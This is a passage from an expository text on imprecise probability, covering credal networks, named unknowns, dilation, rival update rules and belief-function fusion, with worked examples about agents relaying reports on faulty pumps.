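Real systems also branch and merge. A credal network represents such a system as a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. Each variable has a credal set for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. If every set contains one distribution, the network is an ordinary Bayesian network.

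Someone also has to decide what it means for two variables to be independent when their probabilities are uncertain. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, compare the two usual definitions:

- Under strong independence, the joint credal set comes from exact distributions in each of which the variables are independent in the ordinary sense.
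- Under epistemic irrelevance, observing one variable doesn't change the credal set for the other.

One of their examples, adapted to the factory, shows the difference. Suppose a pump has two valves, each worn with probability 0.4 to 0.5, and it runs smoothly only if both are worn or neither is. The lower probability that it runs smoothly is 0.5 under strong independence and 5/11, or about 0.45, under epistemic irrelevance.

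The lower figure comes from a distribution in which both valves are worn with probability 2/11, and the other three cases (only the first worn, only the second worn, neither worn) have probability 3/11 each. The valves are correlated, because the first is worn with probability 0.4 if the second is worn and 0.5 if the second is fine. But both values lie in the range the agent started with, so an agent that knows only that range keeps the same range for one valve after inspecting the other. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (De Bock, 2017) describes epistemic irrelevance as a relaxed form of independence that permits mild correlation.

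Strong independence suits a case where each valve has a definite but unknown chance of being worn and nothing links the two valves. If the agent can claim only that inspecting one valve would not change its range of probabilities for the other, it should give the wider answer.

Mauá and colleagues proved that strong independence and epistemic irrelevance give identical bounds when a chain is used to predict its last state from earlier observations. The bounds can differ when an agent reasons backwards, for example from a late shipment to the condition of the part. In one example, a hidden state changes over time and each stage produces one observation. Given the later observation, the lower probability of a particular earlier observation was 4/7 (about 0.57) under strong independence and 13/28 (about 0.46) under epistemic irrelevance, so only strong independence would justify saying that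 the earlier observation was more likely than not.

The definitions also differ in how hard the exact bounds are to calculate. The table shows the results that Mauá and colleagues proved or collected. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

| Shape of the network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
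|---|---|---|
| Chain that predicts its last state | Fast | Fast |
| Tree (at most one parent each) | NP-hard | Fast |
| At most one path between any two variables | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Several paths between some variables | Harder still (NP^PP-hard) | Harder still (NP^PP-hard) |

The result for trees under strong independence holds even when each variable has only three possible values. With two values, a fast method exists for any network with at most one path between any two variables. De Bock explains that a network under strong independence is a set of Bayesian networks, so programmers can adapt existing algorithms but must then search a great many combinations. Under epistemic irrelevance, the usual product formula fails and programmers need new algorithms, which have proved surprisingly efficient for trees.

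These results describe how the computation grows in the worst case. A system of five agents with a few possible answers each is small enough to search directly. Larger systems may still run into the difficulty in the last row, which covers any design in which one agent's output reaches another by two routes.

### One unknown treated as two

A range can also widen unnecessarily because the calculation doesn't account for two parts of a chain depending on the same unknown. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) explain this with two short programs in *Compositional imprecise probability*.

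Both programs flip a fair coin and output red, green or blue. They also use unknowns, yes-or-no facts about which there is no information at all. In the first program there is one unknown, x:

- On heads, the output is red if x is true and green if it is false.
- On tails, the output is red if x is true and blue if it is false.

If x is true, the output is red. If x is false, the output is green or blue, with probability 0.5 each. Nobody knows how likely x is to be true, so the credal set contains every mixture of these two distributions. Green and blue are equally likely in every mixture.

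The second program uses x on heads but a separate unknown, y, on tails. This allows two more cases. If x is true and y is false, heads gives red and tails gives blue, so blue has probability 0.5 and green has probability 0. If x is false and y is true, green has probability 0.5 and blue has probability 0. The probabilities of green and blue can now differ by up to 0.5.

A list of ranges does not show the difference. In both programs, red has a probability from 0 to 1, and green and blue each have a probability from 0 to 0.5. But a bet that wins a dollar on green and loses a dollar on blue has an expected gain of zero in the first program and anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 dollars in the second.

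Sending full credal sets doesn't solve the problem if each agent works them out separately. Suppose one agent flips the coin and the next picks the colour. The second agent's report contains two sets, "any mixture of red and green" for heads and "any mixture of red and blue" for tails, but omits the constraint that the mixture must be the same in both. The usual way of composing convex sets therefore allows every pairing, which turns the first program into the second.

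Liell-Cock and Staton show that no cleverer rule for unlabelled unknowns can avoid this without giving up some ordinary law of reasoning. Start with the first program and make these changes:

1. Flip the coin before drawing x. The order of two unrelated steps shouldn't matter.
2. Move the draw of x inside each branch. A step that both branches share can happen before or after the split.
3. In the tails branch, call the variable y. The name of a variable shouldn't matter.
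4. Draw both x and y in each branch, ignoring the one that isn't needed, then move both draws back to the start.

The result is the second program. Each step looks harmless, but after the second step the text contains two draws and no longer shows whether they refer to the same fact.

Their solution gives each unknown a permanent name. The draw in the first program is named a₁, and it keeps that name in both branches after the move, even if one branch calls the resulting variable y. The second program needs both a₁ and a₂, so the two programs remain distinct and all the ordinary laws hold.

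Mathematically, a program with named unknowns is a table with one probability distribution for each setting of the unknowns. The first program's table has two entries and the second's has four. Composing two programs means composing their entries, with any shared unknown set the same way in both. The credal set is formed only at the end, by taking all mixtures of the entries.

The tighter-bounds theorem compares this with the usual method. Let f and g be two steps, and let R turn a table with names into plain credal sets. Then

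R(g after f) ⊆ R(g) after R(f).

The set on the left, computed by keeping the names until the end, always lies inside the set on the right, computed by dropping them after each step. Keeping the names can therefore make the answer tighter but never looser. A second theorem shows that the names are necessary, because merging any more of these tables would either make different credal sets indistinguishable or break one of the laws.

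### Long chains and new evidence

In a repeated process, ignoring that every step shares the same unknown probabilities can make the range of results much wider. For example, suppose an ordering agent overreacts to each delivery. After a late delivery it orders early, and the next delivery is late with probability 0.1 to 0.3. After a punctual one it waits too long, and the next is late with probability 0.7 to 0.9. If the true probabilities within these ranges can change with every delivery, the long-run probability of a late delivery lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If they are fixed but unknown, it lies between 0.44 and 0.56, a range only a quarter as wide.

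The standard theory gives the wider answer because it lets the true probabilities vary with the whole history, provided they stay inside the sets. An imprecise Markov chain is therefore more than a collection of ordinary Markov chains, as De Cooman, De Bock and Lopatatzidis (2014) stress in *A Study of Imprecise Markov Chains*. This is appropriate if a different agent with its own faults performs each step, but too cautious if one agent with stable habits performs them all. For agents like B the distinction doesn't matter, because fixed rates also give lowest and highest long-run values of 0.25 and 0.75.

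Software for such calculations is starting to appear. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) presents a working programming language, built inside Haskell, that tracks which named unknowns each program depends on. The language compiles random choices and unknowns the same way and treats them differently only when it calculates the answer. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) develops a simpler, related approach that leaves out the names, so it cannot use them to link choices in different parts of a program.

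Gürtler and Kaminski (2026), in *noDice*, built a tool that also takes in evidence, which Liell-Cock and Staton had left as an open question. The tool treats each use of an unknown as a separate choice. In one example, a vehicle crosses a runway at a speed that can change at every step, and the tool finds a probability of at most 3.6 percent that the vehicle is still on the runway after three sensor readings. If the speed were unknown but constant, the maximum would be 3.55 percent, so the extra freedom barely raises the maximum here.

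Evidence causes a different difficulty, which Gürtler and Kaminski demonstrate with another small program. A fair coin selects one of two branches. The first gives "yes" with probability 0.75. The second uses an unknown number, either 0.5 or 0.05, as both the probability of seeing a particular piece of evidence and the probability of "yes" afterwards. On its own, the second branch is most likely to give "yes" when the number is 0.5. But after the evidence is observed, the whole program's probability of "yes" is 0.67 if the number is 0.5 and 0.72 if it is 0.05. The smaller number makes the evidence so rare in the second branch that the answer almost certainly came from the first.

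An agent in the second branch that reports only "0.05 to 0.5" therefore leaves out how likely the evidence was under each setting of the unknown, which the receiver needs. Evidence can also widen a range no matter how the evidence turns out, an effect called dilation.

### A message with labelled unknowns

Agents can use named unknowns without a special programming language. Suppose A's range is 0.6 to 0.8 only because A doesn't know whether the pump came from the old plant or the new one, and B's ranges have the same cause. Parts from the old plant are faulty more often than parts from the new one, but spares are in stock and the plant is close to the customer. The new plant is far away, and its spares are scarce.

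| Plant | Faulty | Late if faulty | Late if sound | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| New | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |

If A sends "0.6 to 0.8", B has to report 0.46 to 0.78. The upper end assumes the part came from the old plant and the shipment from the new one, which is impossible. If A instead sends "unknown: plant; faulty 0.8 if old, 0.6 if new", B can match the label to its own records and report 0.58 to 0.66. Both calculations use the same three pairs of numbers, but the labelled message gives a range a quarter as wide.

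B should then pass on the label too, with a probability of lateness for each plant, because a later agent's figures may also depend on the plant. B adds any uncertainty of its own under new labels. Only the last agent needs to turn the table into a range.

Every new yes-or-no unknown may double the size of the table, so ten unknowns can require 1,024 rows. One of Chu and Shen's models could use a table with that many rows reliably only with extra reasoning. An agent can shorten the message by replacing a label with a range. This is safe by the tighter-bounds theorem, because the resulting credal set still contains every distribution that the full table allows.

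Giving two different unknowns the same label can make the range too narrow. If A's doubt were about the plant but B's were about the weather, a shared label would give a range of 0.58 to 0.66, when the true value could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.78. An agent that can't tell whether its unknown is the same as the sender's should therefore use a new label and accept the wider range.

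## Can new evidence make a set of probabilities less useful?

An agent that holds a credal set needs a rule for taking in new evidence. The usual one is the generalized Bayes rule, which updates every distribution in the set by ordinary Bayes' rule and keeps all the results. If H is the event of interest and E is the evidence, the new lower and upper probabilities are

P̲(H | E) = min [P(H and E) / P(E)] and P̄(H | E) = max [P(H and E) / P(E)],

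over all P in the credal set, provided that every P gives E a probability above zero. If the original set contains the true distribution, the updated set contains the correctly updated version of it. But the rule can turn an exact probability into a range from 0 to 1, and sometimes it does so whatever the evidence turns out to be.

### A report that two answers agree

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a second event has an unknown probability β and is independent of the coin. The four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

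| | Second event happens | Second event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | β/2 | (1 − β)/2 |
| Tails | β/2 | (1 − β)/2 |

Suppose a fair coin is tossed independently of an event whose probability, β, could be anything from 0 to 1. A witness who knows both results reports only whether they match. They match if the coin lands heads and the event happens, or if it lands tails and the event doesn't. The probability of a match is β/2 + (1 − β)/2 = 1/2, whatever β is, so the probability of heads given a match is (β/2)/(1/2) = β. If the results differ, the probability of heads is 1 − β. Either report therefore widens the probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0 to 1, which is called dilation.

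The same thing can happen at a hand-off. Suppose half the pumps in a warehouse are for export, so agent B gives the next pump a 0.5 probability of being for export. B has no idea how common cracked casings are, but knows they have nothing to do with a pump's destination. A checking agent looks up whether this pump is for export and whether its casing is cracked, and tells B only that the two answers agree. B's probability that the pump is for export now ranges from 0 to 1, and the range would have been the same if the answers had disagreed.

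If B knows something about cracks, the effect is smaller or disappears. If B puts the probability of a crack between 0.3 and 0.9, "agree" gives a range of 0.3 to 0.9 for export and "disagree" gives 0.1 to 0.7. Both ranges contain the original 0.5. If B puts the probability of a crack between 0.7 and 0.9, the ranges are 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3, so B learns something either way. Dilation occurs here only if B's range for cracks extends to both sides of 0.5, because B then can't tell whether "agree" counts for or against export.

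Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved a general version of this in 1993. Pedersen and Wheeler explain in *Demystifying Dilation* that evidence can dilate an event in a closed, convex credal set only if, for each possible result, some distribution in the set makes the event and the result independent. The two are negatively correlated under the distributions at the lower end of the new range and positively correlated under those at the upper end. If the event and the evidence are independent under every distribution, dilation can't occur. The coin is independent of the second event in this sense, but not of the report that they match.

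These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed an exact characterisation, but *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2019) gives counterexamples to it.

### Is dilation a defect?

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation counts against imprecise probabilities. It seems odd that an agent's probability for a fair coin should widen from 1/2 to the range 0 to 1 because the agent learns that the coin matched something it knows nothing about. White also appealed to the reflection principle, which says that people should already hold the opinions they expect to hold later. B knows that it will have the range 0 to 1 whichever message arrives, so it should apparently start with that range.

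The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies using the committee picture of a credal set. A member who thinks 90 percent of casings are cracked moves to 0.9 after "agree" and to 0.1 after "disagree". These average 0.5, so this member satisfies the reflection principle, as does every other member. The two messages produce the same range but different sets of distributions, because they move each member in opposite directions. White's argument treats the range as if it were B's whole opinion.

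A medical example makes dilation look reasonable. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) describe a trial that randomly assigns two patients, Oreta and Tang, to different treatments. Before the assignment, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 0.5 by symmetry. Once the doctors know who received which treatment, that probability depends on which treatment is better, which nobody knows. The original 0.5 came from the randomisation, not from knowledge about the treatments, so a narrow range does not always mean that evidence is plentiful.

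Critics can still object that dilation makes free information harmful. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with exact probabilities never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) notes that dilation conflicts with this result. Suppose B can pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the pump is for export. Before any message, B expects to gain 10 cents. After either message, its expected result ranges from a loss of 40 cents to a gain of 60, so a cautious agent would refuse the ticket. B might then prefer not to hear from the checker. However, B could decide in advance to buy the ticket whichever message arrives, and every distribution in its set gives this plan an expected gain of 10 cents.

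Pedersen and Wheeler take a middle position, accepting dilation as a useful warning when there may be an unknown interaction, such as two tosses of a fair coin where the first may influence the second. They call it improper when the agent's model leaves out something the agent knows about how the events are related. For the independent coin, they argue that an agent can consistently keep 0.5 after hearing "match". Their test is a series of even bets on the coin, settled only when the two results match. A player who guesses heads or tails at random expects to break even whatever the unknown β is. An opponent who knew the player was using any other strategy could choose β to exploit it.

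This test doesn't show that the probability is still 0.5, because random guessing breaks even on average on any even-money bet, whatever the probability of heads. And if the witness is truthful, every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of β after a match. Keeping 0.5 also throws information away. If agent C, further down the chain, learns that 90 percent of casings are cracked, "agree" should raise its probability of export to 0.9. C can work this out only if B reports that the probability of export now equals the unknown crack rate, and neither "0.5" nor "0 to 1" tells it that.

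### An agent that can't learn

Suppose an agent begins with no assumptions about a hypothesis, so its credal set gives every probability from 0 to 1. It then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of L in favour of the hypothesis. A member of the set that started at q moves to

Lq / (Lq + 1 − q).

This is 0 when q is 0 and 1 when q is 1, and it takes every value in between, so the range is still 0 to 1 however large L is. Excluding exactly 0 and 1 doesn't help, because some members start arbitrarily close to 0. Evidence with L equal to a million lifts a member from one in a million to about 0.5, but other members started even lower. Philosophers call this failure of the range to narrow belief inertia.

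The untested coin is an extreme case. If the credal set includes, for every possible bias, a distribution that is certain of that bias, the probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 1 after a hundred heads in a row.

The statistician Peter Walley accepted that starting with a vacuous set of probabilities leads to a vacuous result, but observed that starting with a nearly vacuous set can lead to reasonable conclusions. The table shows the lower end of the range after evidence of two different strengths.

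| Starting range | Lower end if L = 10 | Lower end if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 to 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The agent can now learn, but how fast it learns depends on how close its starting range comes to 0 and 1, and someone has to choose that range. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further than Walley, arguing that a vacuous state is never a legitimate opinion. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise opinions.

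If a developer tells an agent to "assume nothing" and to use the generalized Bayes rule, no evidence can change the agent's range of probabilities. A similar problem arises if B receives "0 to 1" from A and uses it as a starting point, because B's own evidence then has no effect on the range. B can avoid wasting that evidence by passing on its strength, L, along with the range.

### Two other rules

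Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explore whether a different update rule could avoid dilation. Gong and Meng compare the generalized Bayes rule with two alternatives, both originally designed for belief functions. Dempster's rule of conditioning, a special case of his rule for merging reports, divides one maximum by another:

P̄(H | E) = max P(H and E) / max P(E).

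The geometric rule divides one minimum by another:

P̲(H | E) = min P(H and E) / min P(E).

In each case, the other end of the range is one minus the corresponding figure for "not H". In terms of mass functions, Dempster's rule keeps the part of each set of possibilities that is compatible with the evidence, and discards a set only if no part of it is compatible. The geometric rule keeps only the sets that lie entirely within the evidence. Both rules then rescale the remaining masses to sum to one.

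The rules give three different answers to an old puzzle about three prisoners, here named Ada, Ben and Carl. The authorities have pardoned one of them at random and will execute the other two. Ada asks the guard to name one of the others who will die, and the guard truthfully says "Ben". If Carl has the pardon, the guard had to name Ben. If Ada has it, the guard could choose, and named Ben with some unknown probability δ. The probability of "Ada is pardoned and the guard says Ben" is therefore δ/3, while the probability of "Carl is pardoned and the guard says Ben" is 1/3. Ada's chance is now

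(δ/3) / (δ/3 + 1/3) = δ/(1 + δ).

As δ goes from 0 to 1, this goes from 0 to 1/2, and that range is the generalized Bayes answer. For the upper end, Dempster's rule divides the largest value of δ/3, which is 1/3, by the largest probability that the guard says "Ben", which is 2/3, and gets 1/2. Its lower end is also 1/2. For the lower end, the geometric rule divides the smallest value of δ/3, which is 0, by the smallest probability that the guard says "Ben", which is 1/3, and gets 0. Its upper end is also 0.

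| Rule | Ada's chance before | After "Ben" | After "Carl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The exact answers depend on assumptions that cannot all be true. If the guard says "Ben", Dempster's rule assumes the guard was certain to say "Ben" if Ada has the pardon, but if the guard says "Carl", it assumes the guard was certain to say "Carl". The geometric rule instead assumes the guard was certain to say the name that was not given. If the guard actually chooses at random, Ada's true chance is still 1/3, which only the generalized Bayes range contains.

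Both alternatives also lead to a sure loss, which means that every message moves the whole range in the same direction. Under Dempster's rule, Ada would first pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she dies, because she thinks her probability of dying is 2/3. Whichever man the guard then names, she would pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she lives. She has then spent $1.05 on two tickets that together always pay $1. The geometric rule allows a similar loss with the tickets in reverse order.

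Under generalized Bayes, Ada's chance could be 1/2 after "Ben" or 1/2 after "Carl", but both can't be true of the same guard, because the first requires δ = 1 and the second requires δ = 0. Ada can still use the wide range to make a decision. If she could swap places with Carl after hearing "Ben", she should, because his chance is at least 1/2 and hers is at most 1/2.

### What the message means

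In another of Gong and Meng's cases, taken from the statistician Andrew Gelman, a boxer is about to fight a wrestler and nobody knows who is likelier to win. A witness later reports that a fair coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Unlike the earlier coin example, this one does not assume that the coin and the fight are independent. The generalized Bayes rule leaves the boxer's probability of winning at [0, 1] and dilates the probability of heads from 0.5 to [0, 1]. Dempster's rule leaves the probability of heads at 0.5 and narrows the boxer's from [0, 1] to exactly 0.5. It would also give the boxer 0.5 if the witness had reported that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer lost. The geometric rule gives no answer because the lowest probability of the reported event is zero.

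Gong and Meng point out that the witness could mean two things. If the witness happened to see both results and noticed that they matched, the generalized Bayes answer makes sense. If the witness knows that the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance is 0.5. A message that two agents agree is ambiguous in the same way, because one may have copied the other. To update correctly, the receiver has to know how the sender came to send the message and what else it could have sent.

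Gong and Meng prove that the ranges from Dempster's rule and the geometric rule lie inside the generalized Bayes range. Dempster's rule gets its upper end by dividing the largest P(H and E) in the set by the largest P(E). The generalized Bayes rule divides that same P(H and E) by the P(E) of the distribution it came from, so Dempster's upper end can't be higher.

The two narrower rules can also contradict each other. Gong and Meng prove that if a yes-or-no piece of evidence dilates an event under one of them, it narrows the range under the other. In their invented example, a poll asks people which of two candidates they support and which of two parties they identify with, and some people skip a question. The table shows the range for one candidate's support before and after learning a voter's party. The figures are the same for both parties.

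| | One fifth skip both questions | Nobody skips both |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| Generalized Bayes | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Dempster's | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Geometric | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

Dempster's rule can learn from a vacuous start, as the boxer's case shows, but it can lead to a sure loss. The generalized Bayes rule never leads to a sure loss, but it can't learn from a vacuous start. The geometric rule has both problems. For a chain whose ranges have to contain the true frequency, the generalized Bayes rule is the safest of the three.

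### When ranges have to narrow

*Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) studies the opposite of dilation, in which an agent's range of probabilities narrows whatever the agent observes. Constriction is suspicious for the same reason White thought dilation was, since an agent that knows in advance that its range will narrow could apparently narrow it before observing anything.

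The generalized Bayes rule can't cause constriction if the range includes its endpoints, as it does for any closed credal set. In that case, some distribution in the set gives the event its lowest starting probability. Its updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must average back to that starting value, so they can't all be higher. The lower end of the range therefore stays the same or falls for at least one result, and by the same argument the upper end stays the same or rises for at least one result. Caprio and Seidenfeld found an exception for a range without endpoints, but it needs an experiment with infinitely many possible results. They also state that the geometric rule can't cause constriction, but Gong and Meng's poll is a counterexample.

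A range must narrow when an agent replaces a set with a single distribution from its interior, for example by averaging. Repeated averaging also narrows the range of opinions in a group. In a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of everyone's opinions. Suppose two agents start at 0.6 and 0.8, and each gives its own opinion a weight of 80 percent. After five rounds they are at about 0.69 and 0.71, although neither has learned anything new about the part.

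Bayesian agents who treat each other's opinions as evidence behave differently. In a model by the economist Robert Aumann, agents announce their probabilities and update on what they hear until they agree. Caprio and Seidenfeld show that the final answer in this model can't always lie strictly between the lowest and highest initial opinions. For example, if the reports of 0.6 and 0.8 come from independent evidence, and faulty and sound parts are equally common, multiplying the odds gives a probability of about 0.86, higher than either report. A developer whose agents always settle between their opening answers therefore has reason to suspect that they are averaging their opinions instead of learning from each other's evidence.

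## How do belief functions carry and combine reports, and when do they mislead?

Multiplying odds lets agents learn from each other's independent evidence, but each agent has to supply an exact probability. With a mass function, an agent can put some weight on what its evidence supports and leave the rest uncommitted. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory of belief functions in the 1960s and 1970s, and engineers have since used it to merge sensor readings and expert opinions.

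Agent A's report puts 0.6 on "faulty", 0.2 on "sound" and 0.2 on "faulty or sound". Arnaud Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, defines belief and plausibility as two sums over the masses m:

bel(X) = the sum of m(Y) over every non-empty set Y that lies inside X

pl(X) = the sum of m(Y) over every set Y that overlaps X.

For "faulty", these are 0.6 and 0.8. With more possible answers, the masses can contain information that a list of ranges leaves out. Suppose a part has one of four defects, and A puts 0.5 on "crack", 0.3 on "crack or worn seal" and 0.2 on the set of all four. The belief that the defect is a crack or a worn seal is then 0.8. If A sent only a range for each defect, B could work out a belief of only 0.6, because the ranges allow the other two defects, a wrong size and a bad casting, to have probability 0.2 each.

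### Answering a new question

To pass on A's report in series, B needs a mass function for each condition of the part. B's ranges can be read as two such functions. If the part is faulty, B puts 0.7 on "late", 0.1 on "on time" and 0.2 on "either". If it is sound, B puts 0.1 on "late", 0.7 on "on time" and 0.2 on "either".

The masses A put on "faulty" and "sound" are easy to carry forward. The difficulty is the 0.2 on "faulty or sound". Philippe Smets, who developed his own version of the theory, gave a method for this in 1993 that treats B's two conditional reports as separate pieces of evidence. "Late" follows from "faulty or sound" only if both reports point to "late", which has probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. "Late" remains possible unless both point to "on time", so its plausibility is 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93. The totals are

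bel(late) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.454

pl(late) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.786.

The credal calculation gave 0.46 to 0.78. It assigns the uncommitted 0.2 to whichever condition gives the more extreme result, so it uses 0.1 for the lower end and 0.9 for the upper end, where Smets's method uses 0.07 and 0.93. The results differ only because Smets's method treats B's two conditional reports as independent. If they were instead dependent, so that the sound-part report pointed to "late" only when the faulty-part report did too, 0.07 would become 0.1, and the result would match the credal range.

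Smets's range always contains the credal one, because a product of probabilities is never larger than the smallest of them. This makes it safe, but B's belief in a delay is, oddly, lower when B doesn't know whether the part is faulty (0.07) than when B knows it is faulty (0.7) or knows it is sound (0.1). The computer scientist Judea Pearl objected to belief functions partly because they can give results like this.

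The extra width also builds up along a chain. With many agents like B, the range settles at about 0.21 to 0.79 under Smets's method, compared with 0.25 to 0.75 for the credal range.

### Discounting a sender

So far B has accepted A's report at face value. If B has doubts about A, it can discount the report by multiplying the committed masses by a reliability α and moving the remainder to the set of all answers. Martin, Osswald and colleagues (2009), in *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs*, give the classical formula:

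m′(X) = α m(X) for every set X except the full one

m′(all answers) = α m(all answers) + 1 − α.

Subjective logic applies this idea to networks of trust. It belongs to one of the ten families of trust model that Song and Barber (2026) review in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*. An opinion in subjective logic has three parts that sum to one: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. If x is B's opinion of A as a source and y is A's opinion about the part, B's discounted opinion is

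x ⊗ y = (x_b y_b, x_b y_d, x_d + x_u + x_b y_u).

B's belief in A serves as α. Whether B distrusts A or knows nothing about A, B ignores the report rather than believing the opposite.

If every agent trusts the one before it at 0.9, then 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the committed mass is left after five hops. A's report becomes 0.35 on "faulty", 0.12 on "sound" and 0.53 on "either", so the range for a fault is 0.35 to 0.88. The five nearly faithful relays produced the same range because each copied its input at least 90 percent of the time and did something unknown otherwise, which is what a discount of 0.9 describes. Repeated discounting therefore also leads to a vacuous answer.

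Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014) object in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* that this formula handles the amount of evidence badly. In subjective logic, p observations in favour of a claim and n against it give the opinion (p, n, 2)/(p + n + 2). Suppose B has seen A succeed 18 times and never fail, so its trust in A is 0.9. If A now reports a million observations, all in favour of a claim, the discounted opinion is about (0.9, 0, 0.1), the same opinion B would form from 18 favourable observations of its own.

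Škorić and colleagues propose reducing the amount of evidence instead:

α · (b, d, u) = (αb, αd, u) / (α(b + d) + u).

If each hop keeps 90 percent of the evidence, the uncommitted part of A's report rises from 0.20 to 0.30 after five hops under the newer formula, and to 0.53 under the older one. The older formula makes sense when A may have examined the wrong part, because more observations would not reduce that doubt, while the newer one makes sense when A tends to count some observations that it should have thrown out.

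The two formulas also differ when one sender supplies several reports. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Alice has the opinion (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) about Bob's recommendations, and Bob sends her the results of two separate experiments. With the older formula, her remaining uncertainty is 0.345 if she discounts each result and then merges them, but 0.449 if she merges them first and discounts once. Discounting each result separately treats her doubt about Bob as two unrelated doubts, although an unreliable Bob would probably have spoiled both experiments. The standard remedy in subjective logic is to arrange the calculation so that each trust link appears only once, but some networks with cross-links or loops don't allow this unless a link is deleted and its information lost. With the newer formula, Alice gets the same answer in either order.

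### Dempster's rule

When two agents report on the same question, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass in one report by every mass in the other. Each product goes to the answers that the two sets have in common. If they have none, the product counts as conflict. The rule then discards the conflict K and scales up the rest:

m₁₂(C) = [the sum of m₁(X) m₂(Y) over all X and Y whose overlap is C] / (1 − K).

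Suppose a second inspector, working independently, sends the same report as A. The table shows the nine products.

| | Faulty (0.6) | Sound (0.2) | Either (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty (0.6) | faulty 0.36 | conflict 0.12 | faulty 0.12 |
| Sound (0.2) | conflict 0.12 | sound 0.04 | sound 0.04 |
| Either (0.2) | faulty 0.12 | sound 0.04 | either 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.60 for "faulty", 0.12 for "sound", 0.04 for "either" and 0.24 for conflict. Dividing the first three by their total, 0.76, gives 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05, so the range for a fault narrows from 0.6–0.8 to 0.79–0.84. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) shows the same calculation for a robot's map, where each square is either occupied or free.

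Under this rule, a vacuous report changes nothing, so an agent with no evidence can't dilute the others' evidence. The order of merging doesn't matter. If both reports contain only exact probabilities, the rule multiplies the two probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the ordinary Bayesian calculation when all answers start out equally likely.

Arnaud Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, notes that the rule requires independent, reliable sources. He also warns against treating K as a measure of disagreement; in the table, two identical reports produced a K of 0.24. His preferred measure is based on the distance between two mass functions and falls to zero when the sets in one report fit inside those in the other. He suggests discounting the sources that conflict most with the rest. This would help against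 a broken sensor, but it would also give less weight to an agent that had noticed something the others missed.

### Zadeh's case

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine the same patient. The first assigns 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a tumour, and the second assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumour. Their diagnoses overlap only on the tumour, which gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The rule discards the other 0.99 as conflict and rescales the 0.01 to 1, so the tumour gets all the mass even though both doctors thought it unlikely.

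In *DSmT*, Dezert and Smarandache call this result absurd and point out that it doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. The result would still be certainty if each doctor had put 0.5 on the tumour, or 0.0001.

Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs were extreme, because the first doctor gave concussion zero and the second gave meningitis zero. If both are right to rule these out, and the patient must have one of the three conditions, only the tumour is left. Treating the same numbers as ordinary probabilities and multiplying them gives the same answer, so the objection applies just as much to Bayesian calculation. If each doctor had given the other's preferred diagnosis a probability of 0.01 and the tumour 0.09, the same multiplication would give the tumour only 0.31.

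Rolf Haenni replied this way in 2005 and also suggested discounting both doctors by 20 percent. Dezert and Smarandache object that he doesn't explain why the figure should be 20 percent rather than 15 or 22. The table shows how much the choice of discount affects the result.

| Discount | Tumour | Meningitis | Concussion | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 percent | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Under 0.01 |
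| 10 percent | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 20 percent | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Raising the discount from 10 to 20 percent makes little difference. The large change comes from allowing any doubt at all, since even a 1 percent discount lowers the belief in a tumour from 1 to 0.40. Few real sources are perfectly reliable, so discounting seems a good answer to Zadeh's case. But it also shows how fragile the undiscounted rule is, because the result depends on a difference between 100 and 99 percent reliability that nobody could check from a few dozen past cases.

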